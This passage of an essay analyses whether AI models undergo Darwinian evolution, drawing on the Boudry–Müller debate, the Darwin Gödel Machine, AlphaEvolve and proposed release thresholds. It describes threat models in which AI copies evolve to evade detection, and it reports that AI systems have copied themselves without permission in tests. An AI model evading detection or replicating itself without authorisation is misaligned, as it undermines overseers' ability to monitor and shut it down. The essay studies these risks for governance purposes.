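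Copies of an AI can evolve to evade detection only if they inherit whatever makes them hard to detect and some of them survive. Perfect control would end this process, but partial control makes selection stronger than it would be with no control. Boudry accepts this argument and supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, but he thinks current techniques are not bringing us close to such a situation.

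### What a breeder can see

In a shorter version of his argument, published as a comment in *PNAS*, Boudry called the paper's assessment of how close the danger was "overstated". Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered in *Reply to Boudry* in July 2026 that even breeding could go wrong, because people's evaluation of complex AI systems will inevitably be "phenotypic". A phenotype is an organism's observable form and behaviour, as opposed to its genes. Developers can test what a model does without understanding what inside it causes the behaviour, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Müller and colleagues add that AI systems have already copied themselves without permission in tests, but do not attribute this to evolution.

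Suppose a model fails badly once in every 10,000 uses, and its developer tests it 1,000 times. There is about a 90% chance that the tests will show no failure, in which case the developer cannot use them to select against the fault. If people then use the model a million times, it will fail about 100 times.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry grants that evaluation will probably be phenotypic and that this carries some risk. He replies that nearly all domestication worked this way, since people bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. In a passage that Boudry and Friederich quote, Darwin had already noted that "Man can act only on external and visible characters", whereas nature can act on every internal organ.

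Judging models by their behaviour does not make breeding them less Darwinian, because natural selection also acts on genes through their effects. But it does mean that people can control which models reproduce without controlling everything the models pass on. A hidden fault may spread because it happens to accompany a trait that people want, as thin walls could spread among pots along with a popular red glaze.

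Boudry also writes that a deployed language model's future propagation does not depend at all on how successfully it deceives anyone. This is true of a single running instance if nothing from its conversation reaches later ones. It is harder to accept for the model as a whole, because if developers retrain or withdraw models that behave badly, as his comparison with domestication requires, a model's behaviour affects what developers pass on.

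### Breeding programs that rewrite programs

Some AI researchers breed software deliberately. The Japanese company Sakana AI and Jeff Clune's laboratory at the University of British Columbia developed the Darwin Gödel Machine, which is named after a hypothetical program proposed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. Schmidhuber's Gödel Machine would rewrite its own code only after proving mathematically that the change was an improvement. Sakana AI explains in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that such proofs are impractical, so its researchers designed the program to make a change first and then test whether it helped.

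Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Godel Machine*, started with a single coding agent, which uses a language model to write and correct software. The procedure then repeats these steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores.
2. The parent uses the language model to change its own code, for example by giving itself a better tool for editing files.
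3. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks.
4. If it still works as a coding agent, it joins the archive and may become a parent itself.

The language model's weights stay fixed, so only the agents' code evolves. On SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of coding exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

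These agents vary, inherit most of their parents' code and have more offspring if they score well. The system also records every agent's parent and score. The researchers wrote the rule that links score to offspring, so we know why one agent left more offspring than another. That causal link is still missing for openly published models. The agents, which are under almost complete human control, are therefore a clearer case of Darwinian selection than the much freer population of models on Hugging Face.

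Zhang and colleagues also tested a version that had no archive and always modified its latest agent. It improved less. This version resembles guided variation alone, because each change builds on the last one whether or not the last one helped. The comparison suggests that keeping a varied population and choosing parents from it contributed to the gain. It does not show exactly how much, because the archive also lets the system return to weaker agents whose descendants later do well. Dividing the gain between the two terms of the Price equation would require comparing each agent's score with its parent's.

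The changes were not random either, because a language model that can read an agent's code can propose informed improvements. As with the wheel experiments, it matters how often these proposals work, because selection contributes more when many of them fail.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry cite the Darwin Gödel Machine as a technique that moves AI closer to an ecosystem scenario. Boudry disagrees, because people chose the tests that decide which agents reproduce, and none of the agents reproduced in the wild. He seems right about this system. Agents that alter their own code now produce some of the variation, but people still choose what counts as success.

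AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, works in a similar way on programs for mathematics and computing. Language models propose changes, automatic tests score the results, and high-scoring programs become the starting point for further changes. Unlike the agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine, which modify their own code, AlphaEvolve mainly improves other programs. In both systems, people decide what the tests reward.

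*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) describes Continual Harness, a 2026 system, as an agent that revises its own instructions, skills and memory during one continuous run and can also update its model. If there is only one such agent, it changes without reproducing. It could become very capable this way without belonging to a Darwinian population. People could still create such a population by copying the agent several times, letting the copies develop separately and then copying the best of them.

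### Measuring the difference

Shweta Rana and Harpreet Singh find the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios useful, but think that regulators cannot apply it without measurable thresholds. They propose that an assessment of any AI system should examine five properties:

- whether the system can copy itself or start new instances without help
- whether instructions, memories, code or other features persist and pass to later versions
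- whether something produces variation, such as fine-tuning, merging or self-modification
- whether rewards, tests, markets or the need to avoid deletion exert selection
- whether the system can act on the outside world, for example through a browser or rented computers

Three of the five properties, heritable persistence, variation and selection, correspond closely to Lewontin's conditions. The other two, independent copying and access to the outside world, bear on who controls the process. The Darwin Gödel Machine clearly has inheritance, variation and selection, but it runs inside an environment that its researchers set up. Adding all five properties into a single score would hide the difference between meeting Lewontin's conditions and being free of human control.

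Rana and Singh propose six conditions for releasing such a system. Two would prohibit it from deploying itself unsupervised and from acquiring cloud computing by itself. The other four are requirements, such as running agents in an isolated environment and testing whether people can shut them down. None of the six measures how strongly a population is evolving. Their proposal that developers keep records of descent would be more useful for measuring this. If the records covered model merges, instructions and memory as well as weights, researchers could count each variant's offspring and compare the offspring with their parents. They could then estimate how much of the change came from selection, which they cannot do from today's incomplete and voluntary records.

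### When AI does the designing

People still make most of the decisions in these examples, but AI systems are taking over more of the work. In an abstract reprinted by The Living Library, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry list agents that reward and deploy themselves among the developments pushing AI towards open-ended evolution. An agent that scores its own work partly decides what counts as success.

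When AI systems take over parts of AI development, whether the process becomes less Darwinian depends on which parts they take over. Devising changes affects variation, whereas choosing which versions to develop further is selection. Some work, such as writing better software for monitoring experiments, affects neither.

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) names some of these possibilities. It uses "Darwinian evolution" for selection among existing models or agents, and "Lamarckian evolution" for when later ones inherit improvements that earlier ones learned. "Agent-directed evolution" means that an agent controls how to divide effort in the search for improvements. An agent might, for example, devote most of its computing budget to developing one promising version and little to testing unusual ones. This changes how much variation the search produces and where, but selection can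 still act on the results.

Boudry and Friederich expect selection to matter less as AI improves. A highly intelligent system, they argue, would design its successors to its own plans and would have no reason to rely on clumsy trial and error. Such design would be no more blind than breeding by people, even if no person were involved. Müller and colleagues also expect AI systems to improve themselves by design and to inherit acquired traits, which is one reason they think AI could evolve much faster than organisms. Both may be right, because improvement by design could speed up change while reducing the role of selection.

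The Darwin Gödel Machine suggests that selection need not become less important as designers become more capable. Its researchers used selection because a designer could not prove in advance which changes would help. Better designers will predict the effects of simple changes more accurately, but they may also attempt more complex changes whose effects they cannot predict. If testing takes little time and compute, even a very capable designer may prefer to test a thousand versions and keep the best.

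AI-led design could also make parentage clearer. A hammer is not the smith's offspring partly because hammers and smiths are different kinds of thing, an obstacle that disappears when one AI model designs another. The designer would still have to pass on its own features, perhaps by writing the new model's training examples or by favouring designs like its own. Researchers could test this by taking two models that differ in one trait, such as how readily they express uncertainty, and having each design several successors with the same resources. If the successors differed in the same way as their designers, the designers would be parents in the sense that selection requires. If the successors were much the same, the task and the available techniques would explain their form, rather than the designers.
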